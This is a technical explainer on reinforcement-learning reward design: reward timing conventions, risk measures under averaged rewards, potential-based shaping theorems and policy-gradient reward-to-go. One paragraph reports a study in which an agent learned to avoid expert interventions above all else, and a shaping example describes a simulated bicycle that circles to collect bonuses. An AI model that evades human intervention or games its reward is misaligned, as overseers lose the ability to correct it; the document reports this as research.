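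PRISM follows the leaving convention for state rewards. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, the reward accumulated until the model reaches a target excludes the target's own reward. This works well for durations. If every state has a reward of 1, the route from Dock by road to Goal totals 2, the number of steps it takes, whereas counting Goal would make it 3. For a fixed number of steps k, PRISM adds the rewards of states 0 to k − 1, so it again excludes the last state's reward.

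PRISM also requires these accumulated rewards to be zero or more, which rules out the cart's penalties. Adding 20 to every reward would meet this requirement but also favour the longer route. Under the original transition rewards, the bridge's return would rise from 4 to 24 and the road's from 4.4 to 42.4.

Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning programs and simulated tasks, fits the entering convention more naturally. According to *Env*, the documentation of its main class, the function that starts an episode returns the first observation without a reward. Each later call takes an action and returns the next observation with the reward for that action. A reward for arriving at Goal can therefore come with the final observation. The designer of a task can still calculate the reward from the old state, the new one or both.

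Designers treat the last step differently. The default reward in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* is 1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls, up to a limit of 500 steps. An optional setting gives −1 for the step on which it falls and 0 for every other step. Several simulated walking robots used to receive a bonus for being healthy on every step, even when they were unhealthy. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announced a version that gives the bonus only while the robot is healthy, and reported faster learning as a result.

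Gymnasium also marks an episode as terminated if the agent reached a terminal state of the MDP, and as truncated if something outside the MDP, such as a time limit, cut it short. No more reward follows a termination, but the agent would have received more after a truncation, so a learning program should still count the estimated value of the next state when an episode is truncated.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) tests the effect of treating a truncation as a termination. An agent started from an existing policy, and an expert could stop it mid-episode. The researchers set the reward for being stopped to zero but treated each stop as a termination, which cut off all the reward the agent could have collected afterwards. The agent therefore still learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. Because of this result, the researchers chose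 to treat stops as truncations.

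## When does averaging the reward over next states change the best policy?

Averaging a transition reward over the possible next states preserves every policy's expected return but not the distribution of returns. It can therefore change the best policy when the objective depends on more than the expected return, for example on the chance of reaching a target return or the size of a bad loss.

Suppose the cart's owner needs a return of at least 5. With the original rewards, the bridge achieves this with probability 0.8, while the road never does because its return is always 4.4. After averaging, every bridge crossing has a return of 4, so the bridge never reaches 5 either, and the owner no longer has a reason to use it.

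Averaging can also lead a cautious owner to choose the bridge. With γ = 0.8, the road's expected return is −1 + 0.8 × 6 = 3.8, which is lower than the bridge's. The table compares the two routes under four objectives.

| Objective | Bridge, original rewards | Bridge, averaged reward | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Mean minus a tenth of the standard deviation | 2.8 | 4 | 3.8 |
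| Average of the worst fifth of returns | −20 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Entropic risk measure, β = 0.1 | −5.7 | 4 | 3.8 |

Under the original rewards, the road is better on every objective except the expected return, but under the averaged reward, the bridge is better on all of them. The third objective is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) studies among other objectives. The fourth is −(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)], which gives bad returns exponentially more weight and is more cautious when β is larger.

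### What averaging removes

The law of total variance splits the variance of a quantity into the variance within groups and the variance between the groups' means. If each group contains all the steps with the same state and action, the variance of a single reward r is

Var(r) = E[Var(r | s,a)] + Var(E[r | s,a])

Averaging replaces each reward with its group's mean, so the first term disappears and the second stays the same. Averaging removes all of the bridge's variance, which is 0.8 × 6² + 0.2 × 24² = 144 (a standard deviation of 12).

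The variance of a whole return also depends on how each reward relates to what comes next. If we average the reward for just one step, the variance of the reward-to-go from that step falls by

Var(R(s,a,s')) + 2γ Cov(R(s,a,s'), V^π(s'))

The covariance is negative if low rewards tend to lead to good states, and the whole expression can then be negative too. Suppose the first step gives 10 or −10 with equal probability, the second gives the opposite amount, and there is no discounting. The total is always 0. After averaging, the first step always gives 0 but the second still gives 10 or −10, so the total is now 10 or −10 with equal probability.

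### An inventory problem

*Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) gives an example of a warehouse that can hold two units, starts empty and operates for two periods. In each period, the manager can order stock before customers ask for 0, 1 or 2 units, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, each sale brings in 8, and each unit left at the end is worth 1.

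The reward for a period is its revenue minus the cost of any order. It depends on the next state because the remaining stock shows how many units the manager sold. Ordering two units for an empty warehouse gives a reward of −8, 0 or 8, with an average of 0. The highest expected total is 5.625 whether the reward depends on the next state or is averaged over next states.

The form of the reward function matters if the manager wants the best chance of reaching a target. This objective is one version of value-at-risk, a measure from finance that relates a threshold to the probability of exceeding it.

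| Target total | Best chance, true reward | Best chance, averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| At least 7.5 | 0.6875 | 0.25 |

To reach 9, the manager should first order two units. If both sell, the total is 8, and ordering again gives a 0.75 chance of reaching the target. If one sells, the total is 0, and the manager can order one more unit, with a 0.25 chance of selling both and reaching 9. If neither sells, the manager can no longer reach 9. The overall chance is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.3125.

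Under the averaged reward, the first order always gives 0, and the manager can reach 9 only by selling nothing in the first period, which has probability 0.25. The manager then has two units, which earn an average of 8 in the second period, and at least one is left at the end with probability 0.75. The probability of reaching 9 is therefore 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Under the actual reward, however, selling nothing in the first period costs 8, and the manager can't reach 9 from there.

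In the other cases, the averaged model gives every action a zero chance of reaching 9. A planner that breaks these ties by ordering nothing would have a true chance of 0 instead of 0.3125. With a target of 7.5, the same tie-breaking rule happens to give the best policy, but the planner would calculate a 0.25 chance of success when the true chance is 0.6875.

Ma and Yu also studied a version with 500 periods. They considered every policy that uses one fixed rule throughout and approximated the distribution of its total reward with a normal curve. Averaging changed the best chance for most targets between about 1,300 and 1,700 and between about 1,900 and 2,300. For targets near 1,600, the change was about 0.2.

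The costs and prices above can't produce a difference that large, although Ma and Yu say only that the set-up is similar. Suppose the manager orders two units whenever the warehouse is empty and never otherwise. Each order costs 8 and eventually brings in 16, however long the units take to sell. Over 500 periods, the mean total is about 1,800, with a standard deviation of about 58 under the true reward and 53 under the averaged one. Under either reward, this policy has a more than 99.9% chance of reaching 1,600, so the best possible chances under the two rewards can't differ by 0.2. The effect is small because unsold units bring in money later, which makes the covariance negative.

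*State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) used an endless version of the warehouse problem with γ = 0.95, a storage fee and a policy that refills the warehouse every period. It estimated the probability that the return falls below each level and compared these estimates with simulations. The largest gap was 0.145 with the averaged reward and 0.012 with a method that preserves the original rewards.

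### Treating each transition as a state

That method makes each transition into a state, which can then carry the transition's reward. For a fixed policy, it works as follows.

1. For each pair of states s and s', create a new state (s,s') with the reward for moving from s to s'.
2. Let (s,s') lead to (s',s'') with the old probability of moving from s' to s''.
3. Start in (s,s') with the probability that the original process starts in s and then moves to s'.

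A trajectory through s_0, s_1, s_2 and s_3 becomes one through (s_0,s_1), (s_1,s_2) and (s_2,s_3). Its probability is the product of the same numbers, and it collects the same rewards in the same order. The distribution of returns is therefore unchanged, and so is any risk measure that depends only on that distribution.

In the bridge example, this has the same effect as splitting Goal into two terminal states, one for each route.

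The method can greatly increase the number of states. With a fixed policy, n states become up to n². To cover all policies and random rewards, Ma and Yu also include the action and the reward in each new state, and add a zero-reward starting state for each original state. Rewards then arrive one step late, so Ma and Yu divide them by γ. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 possible rewards, the new model can have 100² × 4 × 10 + 100 = 400,100 states.

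In *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping*, Ma and Yu (2019) reduce this number by merging new states that have the same reward and end in the same original state. Merging them is safe because the future depends only on where the last transition ended. They warn that the model often remains very large.

### Keeping the reward inside the calculation

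Some risk measures don't need the extra states. Ma and Yu needed them partly because they used Sobel's 1982 formula for the variance of a return, which assumes that the reward depends only on the current state. But the law of total variance gives a version for transition rewards under a fixed policy:

Var(s) = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s) [ (R(s,s') + γV(s'))² + γ² Var(s') ] − V(s)²

The reward stays inside the sum over next states, where each value is paired with the state it leads to.

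Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, do the same for the entropic risk measure. Without discounting, the exponential of a sum of rewards is a product, so W = E[e^(−βG)] obeys

W(s,a) = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) e^(−βR(s,a,s')) W(s')

For the bridge with β = 0.1, this gives 0.8e^(−1) + 0.2e² ≈ 1.77, which corresponds to the −5.7 in the first table. If we average the reward before taking the exponential, we get e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67, which corresponds to 4.

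*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2026) applies a risk measure at each step. If the state and action determine the cost of a step, it can be added outside the risk measure, because adding a known amount to every outcome raises the risk by that amount. If the cost is random, it has to go inside, together with the next state. With a worst-case measure, the bridge's cost is 20, the larger of −10 and 20, but averaging the cost and adding it outside gives −4.

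A method that accepts only action rewards can still be correct for the problems it covers. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) assumes that the state and action determine the reward. This isn't true of the bridge, so a modeller would have to add states before using the method. Averaging the reward over next states would also make the bridge fit, but the planner would then solve a different problem.

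Su and colleagues show that discounting has a similar problem. Treating γ as the chance of surviving each step preserves expected returns but not risk. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step always gives a discounted total of 10, but if the process instead ends with probability 0.1 after each step, the undiscounted total can be as low as 1. A risk-averse agent cares about the difference, which can be arbitrarily large in some models.

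### When past rewards affect the next action

Even with the right reward, the current state may not contain enough information to choose the best action. Suppose the owner still wants a total of at least 5 but has already earned 1 when the cart reaches Dock. With γ = 0.9, the road now guarantees a total of 5.4, while the bridge still has only a 0.8 chance of reaching the target. The road is now the better choice, although the cart is in the same state as before.

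According to Su and colleagues, the best policies for value-at-risk and CVaR can depend on the whole history. Ávila Pires and colleagues avoid storing the history by adding one number to the state, which they call the stock. In the notation used here, it follows the rule

c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_t)/γ

The stock is the total earned so far, rescaled so the agent can add it directly to its reward-to-go. Its starting value can represent a target. For example, a starting stock of −5 means the agent needs a return of at least 5 to finish at zero or above.

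With the stock in the state, some risk-sensitive objectives become ordinary expected returns. Suppose the objective is the expected value of f(total), for some function f. Without discounting, Ávila Pires and colleagues set the new reward for each step to f(c_{t+1}) − f(c_t). These rewards add up to the last value of f minus the first value, which the agent can't change. With discounting, their method needs a further condition on f.

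In the inventory problem with a target of 9, the stock starts at −9. The function f is 1 if the stock is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The manager gets a reward of 1 when the total reaches the target and −1 when it falls back below. The expected sum of these rewards is the chance of finishing with at least 9.

Averaging the new reward over next states does not change the best policy, because the objective is now an expected return. However, the stock must still add up the original rewards, not their averages. Ma and Yu used a similar method that tracks the running total and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the total reaches the target. They got the correct answer, 0.3125, with the original rewards, but 0.1875 when they averaged the rewards first.

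## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Many changes to the rewards leave the policy with the highest expected return unchanged. The simplest is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

Designers usually want to change some rewards more than others. If the only reward comes at a distant goal, an agent may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily change the best policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that receives 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, without discounting. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2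 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it earns more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

### Potential shaping

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ(s), and changes the reward to

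R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. Going forward and then back now earns a total of −2, which comes only from the reward of −1 for each step.

To see what happens to a whole trajectory, add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

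The term γΦ(s_1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s_2). Everything cancels except the two ends, as when a telescope folds up. After n steps, the return is

G' = G + γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0)

In an endless process with γ below 1 and finitely many states, the middle term shrinks to zero as n grows. That leaves G' = G − Φ(s_0). Every trajectory from s_0 loses the same amount, whatever the agent does, and so every policy's expected return from s_0 falls by that amount as well. In terms of values,

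V'^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

Q'^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − Φ(s)

The advantage is the difference between the two, so it doesn't change. This holds for every policy, so a policy that was nearly optimal before shaping is equally close to optimal afterwards.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with potential energy in physics. The energy needed to carry a weight uphill depends on the start and end points, but not on the route between them.

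The bridge example shows this cancellation. Goal and Ditch are terminal, so for now they have a potential of 0. Suppose Road has a potential of p. The step into Road adds 0.9p to the reward. The step out subtracts p, but it comes one step later, so discounting reduces the loss to 0.9p. The gain and loss are equal, so the road is worth 4.4 for any p.

| Potentials | Safe crossing | Failed crossing | Dock to Road | Road to Goal | Value of bridge | Value of road |
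|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −20 | −1 | 6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Road 6 | 10 | −20 | 4.4 | 0 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Road 6, Dock 4.4 | 5.6 | −24.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

In the last row, each state's potential is its optimal value. The optimal values all become 0, and the average reward for each action equals its old advantage. An agent could then choose correctly by comparing only the average rewards for the next step. As Klassen notes, this would make learning easy, which suggests using an estimate of V* as the potential. For example, in a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and about four in five moves go the right way, a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

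### Why nothing else is safe under unknown dynamics

The derivation does not use the transition probabilities, so a designer can add a potential-based term to the reward without knowing them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse. Apart from positive scaling, any other change to the reward may lead to a best policy that is bad under the original reward, "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

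The reason is easiest to see in a process that never ends. Call the added reward F, and suppose two trajectories from the same state collect different discounted totals of F, say 3 and 1. A designer who knows nothing about the dynamics or the true reward can't rule out that the agent can choose between these trajectories and that the true reward puts the second ahead by 1. Adding F would then put the first ahead by 1.

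A safe F must therefore have the same total along every trajectory from a given state s. Call this total −Φ(s). If a trajectory begins with a move from s to s', its total is F(s,a,s') − γΦ(s'), and this has to equal −Φ(s). Rearranging gives

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

which is potential shaping.

Designers usually know something about which transitions are possible, however. Someone who puts a robot on a grid knows that it can't jump from one corner to another, even without knowing where the walls are. The 1999 proof covers only the case where any transition might be possible, so it doesn't settle whether such partial knowledge makes other additions safe. Jenner and colleagues showed that it often doesn't. Potential shaping is still the only safe addition if, whenever a state might lead to two different next states, a different action might lead to each. The agent might then be able to choose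 between them, which is enough for the argument above.

### The potential of a terminal state

When an episode ends after N steps, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero. Its value depends on where and when the episode ends, which the agent can influence.

Suppose a designer gives Ditch a potential of 5. The reward for a failed crossing rises from −20 to −20 + 0.9 × 5 = −15.5, and the bridge is now worth 8 − 3.1 = 4.9. The road is still worth 4.4, so the best policy is to take the bridge.

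This wouldn't happen in the endless version of the model, where Ditch leads back to itself. Shaping would add 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 to every step spent in Ditch, and those losses would exactly cancel the 4.5 that the cart gained on arrival. If the episode stops at Ditch, the cart keeps the 4.5 because it never takes those later steps.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent prefers the state with zero reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to 0 wherever a trajectory ends prevents this. Skalse and colleagues include this rule in their definition of a potential.

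Grześ's earlier idea was to add no shaping reward on the last transition. This doesn't work either, because the potentials of the states just before the end can still change which policy is best. If Road has a potential of −1, the cart loses 0.9 on entering it and, with no shaping on the last step, never gets it back. The road is then worth 3.5, less than the bridge.

Without discounting, giving all terminal states the same potential leaves the best policy unchanged, because every episode gains the same constant. With discounting, a shared positive potential favours short episodes. A potential of 5 on both Goal and Ditch changes the best choice from the road to the bridge, because the bridge is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 and the road 4.4 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.45.

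Grześ applies the rule to every state where a trajectory stops, even if only a time limit stopped it. The same state can keep its usual potential when it comes in the middle of another trajectory. But a program that adds the estimated value of the next state after a time limit should leave that state's potential in place, because the estimate is already lower by Φ and this cancels the potential in the reward.

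Potential shaping also explains why it rarely matters whether an agent collects a state's reward on entering or on leaving. Start with a reward R(s) on leaving, and use the reward itself as the potential:

R(s) + γR(s') − R(s) = γR(s')

The result is the reward on entering, multiplied by γ. The two timings therefore differ only by shaping and scaling, as long as the potential, here the reward, is 0 at terminal states. The terminal states Goal and Ditch have rewards of 10 and −20, so this condition fails, and the timing changed the best route.

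### What becomes safe once the dynamics are known

Someone who knows that the bridge fails one time in five can make changes that the 1999 theorem doesn't allow. One of them is successor redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution. It changes the rewards for different next states in any way that keeps their average for each state and action:

Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) R'(s,a,s') = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s')

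For example, we can replace the bridge's rewards of 10 and −20 with 5 and 0, since both pairs average 4, or with 4 for every next state. The definition also allows any reward on a transition that can't happen, such as one from Road to Ditch.

Redistribution leaves every policy's action values unchanged, for the same reason that averaging does. No other kind of change does this, because the action values determine the average rewards.

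Whether the two sets of rewards lead to the same choice depends on the probabilities. Suppose the bridge actually holds 85% of the time. Under the original rewards it is worth 5.5, so the cart should take it. Under the rewards of 5 and 0 it is worth only 4.25, so the cart would take the road.

Redistribution, shaping and scaling all preserve more than the best policy. Skalse and colleagues also describe the full class of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a known MDP. A new reward R' belongs to this class if there is some function Ψ of states for which every state and action satisfy

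Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) [ R'(s,a,s') + γΨ(s') ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal in s under the old reward, and for no others.

Every state has at least one optimal action under R, so Ψ(s) equals the largest of the left-hand sides. Ψ therefore satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for R'. This equation has only one solution, so Ψ is the optimal value function under R'. The optimal actions under R' are the ones that reach equality, and by definition these are the optimal actions under R. Conversely, if R' has the same optimal actions as R, the optimal value function under R' serves as Ψ.

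The words "for no others" rule out a reward of 0 everywhere. Under that reward, taking the road is still optimal, but so is every other choice, so an agent might well choose the bridge.

For the cart, the class contains every reward that makes the road worth more than the bridge. Scaling, shaping and redistribution can produce all of these, because there is only one wrong action and scaling can make its disadvantage any size. With a second wrong action, the class also contains rewards that these changes can't produce. Suppose a ferry also goes straight from Dock to Goal, for a reward of 3. The bridge is 0.4 worse than the road, and the ferry is 1.4 worse. Shaping and redistribution keep both gaps, and scaling keeps their ratio, so the ferry is always the worst choice. But a reward that makes the ferry worth 4.3 and the bridge −100 also belongs to the class, because the road is still the best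 choice.

This swap wouldn't affect an agent that always finds the best action. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes, or stops learning too early, might take the ferry when the bridge was the better second choice. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, because learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find an optimal one.

### The effect on risk

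Shaping and redistribution both keep the road's average return 0.4 higher than the bridge's, but they affect the spread of the bridge's returns very differently.

| Reward | Return if the crossing succeeds | Return if it fails | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −20 | 4 | 12 |
| Shaped, with a potential of 4.4 on Dock | 5.6 | −24.4 | −0.4 | 12 |
| Redistributed | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
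| Redistributed | 20 | −60 | 4 | 32 |
| Redistributed | 0 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

Shaping shifts all the returns from a given start by the same amount. An owner who ranks routes by the mean minus a tenth of the standard deviation, or by the average of the worst fifth of returns, will therefore rank them as before. An owner who needs a return of at least 5 has to lower that target to 0.6. If the cart can start in several places with different potentials, the shift depends on the starting place, and the distribution of returns over all starts may change shape.

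Redistribution can make the bridge look almost safe or much more dangerous. In the last row, it even makes the ditch the better outcome. Like averaging, it can therefore mislead a cautious owner.

### How the form of the reward limits these changes

All the changes so far require a reward that can depend on the next state. An action reward is the same for a safe crossing and a failed one, so it cannot be redistributed between them.

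Action rewards still allow some shaping, but the added term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) must not vary between the next states that one action can lead to. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is no restriction when the dynamics are deterministic, because each action in a given state then has only one possible next state. In the cart example, the designer can also still choose any potentials for Dock and Road, because the bridge is the only choice with an uncertain outcome and both of its outcomes have a potential of 0.

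State rewards restrict shaping further. If the cart collects the reward on leaving a state, shaping has to add the same amount at Dock whichever route the cart takes. It adds −Φ(Dock) for the bridge and 0.9Φ(Road) − Φ(Dock) for the road, so Φ(Road) must be 0. Only Φ(Dock) can still be chosen freely, and changing it affects both routes equally. In an endless process, all three forms of reward allow a potential that is the same in every state, which adds a constant to every reward.

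Skalse and colleagues consider the two changes separately at this point, but combining them allows more changes to an action reward. Suppose a truck tows the cart from Ditch to Goal for a reward of 0, so that Ditch is no longer terminal and can have a potential of 5. Shaping would add 4.5 to the reward for a failed crossing and nothing to the reward for a safe one. An action reward must be the same for both outcomes, but we can add the average, 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9, to the reward for every crossing and −5 to the reward for the tow. The bridge is still worth 4.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (−5) = 4.

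Only someone who knows the transition probabilities can be sure that this combined change leaves the best policy unchanged, and the change alters the returns of individual trajectories. Under the averaged reward, safe and failed crossings both had a return of 4. Now a safe crossing has a return of 4.9, and a failed one has 4.9 − 4.5 = 0.4. Restricting the form of the reward therefore removes more ambiguity for someone who observes the returns of trajectories than for someone who observes only which policies are best.

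### Shaping and the speed of learning

Potential shaping can't change the best policy, so its only use is to help an agent find that policy sooner. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential to set the agent's initial Q-values.

After each step, Q-learning corrects its estimate of Q(s,a) in proportion to the error

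r + γ max_{a'} Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

With shaping, the error becomes

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_{a'} Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

= r + γ max_{a'} [Q(s',a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

This is the error of a learner that gets no shaping reward but whose table is higher by Φ. So a shaped learner that starts with zeros and an unshaped one that starts with Q(s,a) = Φ(s) make the same corrections as long as they have the same experiences. For example, if Road has a potential of 6, the shaped cart's first trip to Road gives a reward of 4.4 and so an error of 4.4. An unshaped cart whose table starts at 6 for Road has the same error, −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4.

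The two learners also act alike if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, because adding the same Φ(s) to every action's value doesn't affect the comparison. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against extending the result without qualification to neural networks or to rules that depend on the absolute size of a value. If the values are stored in a table, a designer with a good potential can use it to set the initial values instead of changing the reward.

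A potential can also change during training, as the designer or the agent learns more. According to a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko, which the same review sets out, the sum still telescopes if each step uses the potential in force at departure for the old state and the one in force at arrival for the new state:

γΦ_{k+1}(s') − Φ_k(s)

The number added when the agent arrives in a state must equal the number subtracted when it leaves. Suppose Road has a potential of 6 when the cart arrives but 8 when it leaves. The cart gains 0.9 × 6 and loses 0.9 × 8, so the road is worth only 2.6 and the bridge becomes the better choice.

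*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses an AI model to supply the potential for simulated robot arms. The model compares pairs of camera images and chooses the one closer to a goal described in words. A second network turns these choices into a potential, which improves as more images come in. The paper cites the 2012 theorem, but its method also recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the potential changes. By the review's analysis, this gives the agent a series of ordinary shaping problems, each with a fixed potential, instead of the single process that the theorem covers. Each problem has the same optimal policies as the original task, but the theorem doesn't show how well an agent learns while the reward keeps changing.

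In the experiments, at least, the agent learned well. On a task where the arm presses a button, the image comparisons were right only 59.4% of the time, yet the agent learned faster than with a hand-designed reward. When the researchers replaced the model with a program that always gave the wrong answer, the agent still learned to open a door to earn the original reward. Adding rewards based on the same kind of comparisons without turning them into a potential sometimes led to worse policies.

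Shaping can also make reward-robust learning harder. In this setting, the designer isn't sure of the reward, so the agent trains against an adversary that searches a set of plausible candidates for the worst one. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many candidates differ only by shaping. In their example, two actions lead to the same state, and each has a reward between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice, so the square of candidate reward pairs reduces to a line. An adversary working from noisy estimates can waste effort moving between candidates that rank all policies the same way.

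Liu and colleagues replace each reward with one representative of all the rewards that shaping can turn it into. Jenner and colleagues had shown that each such family contains exactly one reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares. Liu and colleagues instead choose the representative using the distance measure that defines the set of candidate rewards. They prove that the replacement leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged when the potential is set to 0 at the start.

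Both versions of their method did better on all eight tasks they tried. The average return rose by 17.6% with one version and 39.0% with the other, although a few tasks with returns in the thousands dominate those averages. A more telling test used a simulated walking robot whose training rewards they had disturbed. The average return was −188 with the shaping component removed, and it fell steadily to −260 as they added it back. If the potential was 0 wherever the robot fell and ended its episode, as Grześ's rule requires, the best policy was the same throughout, so the whole difference came from how well the agent learned.

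## Why do learning algorithms credit an action only with its reward-to-go?

Q-learning estimates the value of each action and chooses actions by comparing these values. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if high rewards followed them. An action can't affect rewards already received, so these methods usually weight each action by its reward-to-go instead of the full return. Leaving out past rewards doesn't bias the gradient estimate and usually makes it less noisy.

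### The policy gradient

Suppose a policy π has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and let J(θ) be its expected return. The gradient ∇J gives the rate at which J changes with each parameter. A policy-gradient method runs the policy for some episodes, estimates ∇J from them, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction of the estimate.

The probability of a trajectory τ is

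p(τ) = P(s_0) × π(a_0|s_0) P(s_1|s_0,a_0) × π(a_1|s_1) P(s_2|s_1,a_1) × …

J is the sum of p(τ)G(τ) over all trajectories, and only p(τ) depends on θ. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of J is the expectation of G ∇log p(τ). The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The initial state and the dynamics don't depend on θ, so their terms disappear and only the policy's terms remain:

∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) G ]

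The agent can estimate this average from its own episodes without knowing the dynamics. Ronald Williams published this estimator, called REINFORCE, in 1992. The factor ∇log π(a_t|s_t) is the score of the action.

Suppose a single parameter θ sets the cart's probability of taking the road, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score is 1 − p for the road and −p for the bridge. If p = 0.5, a trip by road contributes 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.2 to the estimate, a safe crossing −0.5 × 10 = −5, and a failed crossing −0.5 × (−20) = 10. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the average is 0.1. The positive sign means the cart should take the road more often. But the individual estimates are much larger in magnitude than their average, so it takes many episodes to determine the sign.

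### Why past rewards drop out

The score has an average of zero in every state, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1:

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Now take a reward r_k from a step before t. Once the agent is in s_t and about to act, r_k is a fixed number, so the expectation of r_k times the score of a_t is r_k × 0 = 0. OpenAI's *Proof for Don't Let the Past Distract You* works this out for transition rewards. The reward for step t − 1 may then depend on s_t, but the agent is already in s_t when it chooses a_t, so the argument still holds. Without the past rewards, the gradient is

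∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) (γ^t r_t + γ^(t+1) r_{t+1} + …) ]

The argument doesn't apply to later rewards, because they carry information about the action. If the cart receives −20, it must have taken the bridge, so the score was −0.5.

Past rewards can still add a lot of noise. Suppose the cart earned 100 for a delivery on its way to Dock. The full return includes this 100 whichever route the cart takes next, which adds 50 to the estimate if it takes the road and subtracts 50 if it takes the bridge. These contributions cancel on average when the routes are equally likely, but the average being estimated is only about 0.1.

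Stanford's lecture slides *Policy Gradients* describe a simulated walking robot whose reward is its forward speed. In one episode, it takes a large step backwards and then a small step forwards. The full return is negative, so weighting actions by it makes every action in the episode less likely, including the step forwards. With reward-to-go, the step forwards gets a positive weight.

### A derivation without past rewards

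The proof above puts the past rewards into the formula and then removes them. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, points out that introductory courses often justify this removal with the word "causality" and leave out the mathematics. Siboni's derivation never includes the past rewards.

It starts with prefixes of trajectories. The prefix τ_t contains the states and actions up to a_t. If the reward is an action reward, this is enough to determine r_t. Without discounting, the expected return is the sum of the expected rewards, and each can be an average over its own prefix:

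J = E[r_0] + E[r_1] + E[r_2] + …

The logarithm of a prefix's probability contains policy terms only for the actions in that prefix. The same steps as before therefore give

∇E[r_t] = E[ r_t Σ_{j≤t} ∇log π(a_j|s_j) ]

Each reward multiplies only the scores of the actions up to and including its own step. Summing these products over all rewards and collecting the terms for one action a_j gives r_j + r_{j+1} + …, the reward-to-go, times that action's score. For a transition reward, the prefix must also include the next state. This multiplies the prefix's probability by a transition probability, which doesn't depend on θ and so adds no score.

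Siboni's grouping already appears in GPOMDP, an estimator that Baxter and Bartlett published in 2001, and Siboni doesn't claim a new estimator. *Stochastic Recursive Momentum for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a form of GPOMDP that multiplies each discounted reward by the sum of the scores up to that step.

### Noise and baselines

According to *PAGE-PG* (2022), reward-to-go lowers the variance of the estimate because it removes potentially noisy terms. This is usually true, but not in the earlier example, where the first step gives 10 or −10 at random and the second gives the opposite amount. The full return is always 0, so the full-return estimate is also always 0, which is correct because no action affects the return. The reward-to-go at the second step is 10 or −10, which adds noise to the estimate.

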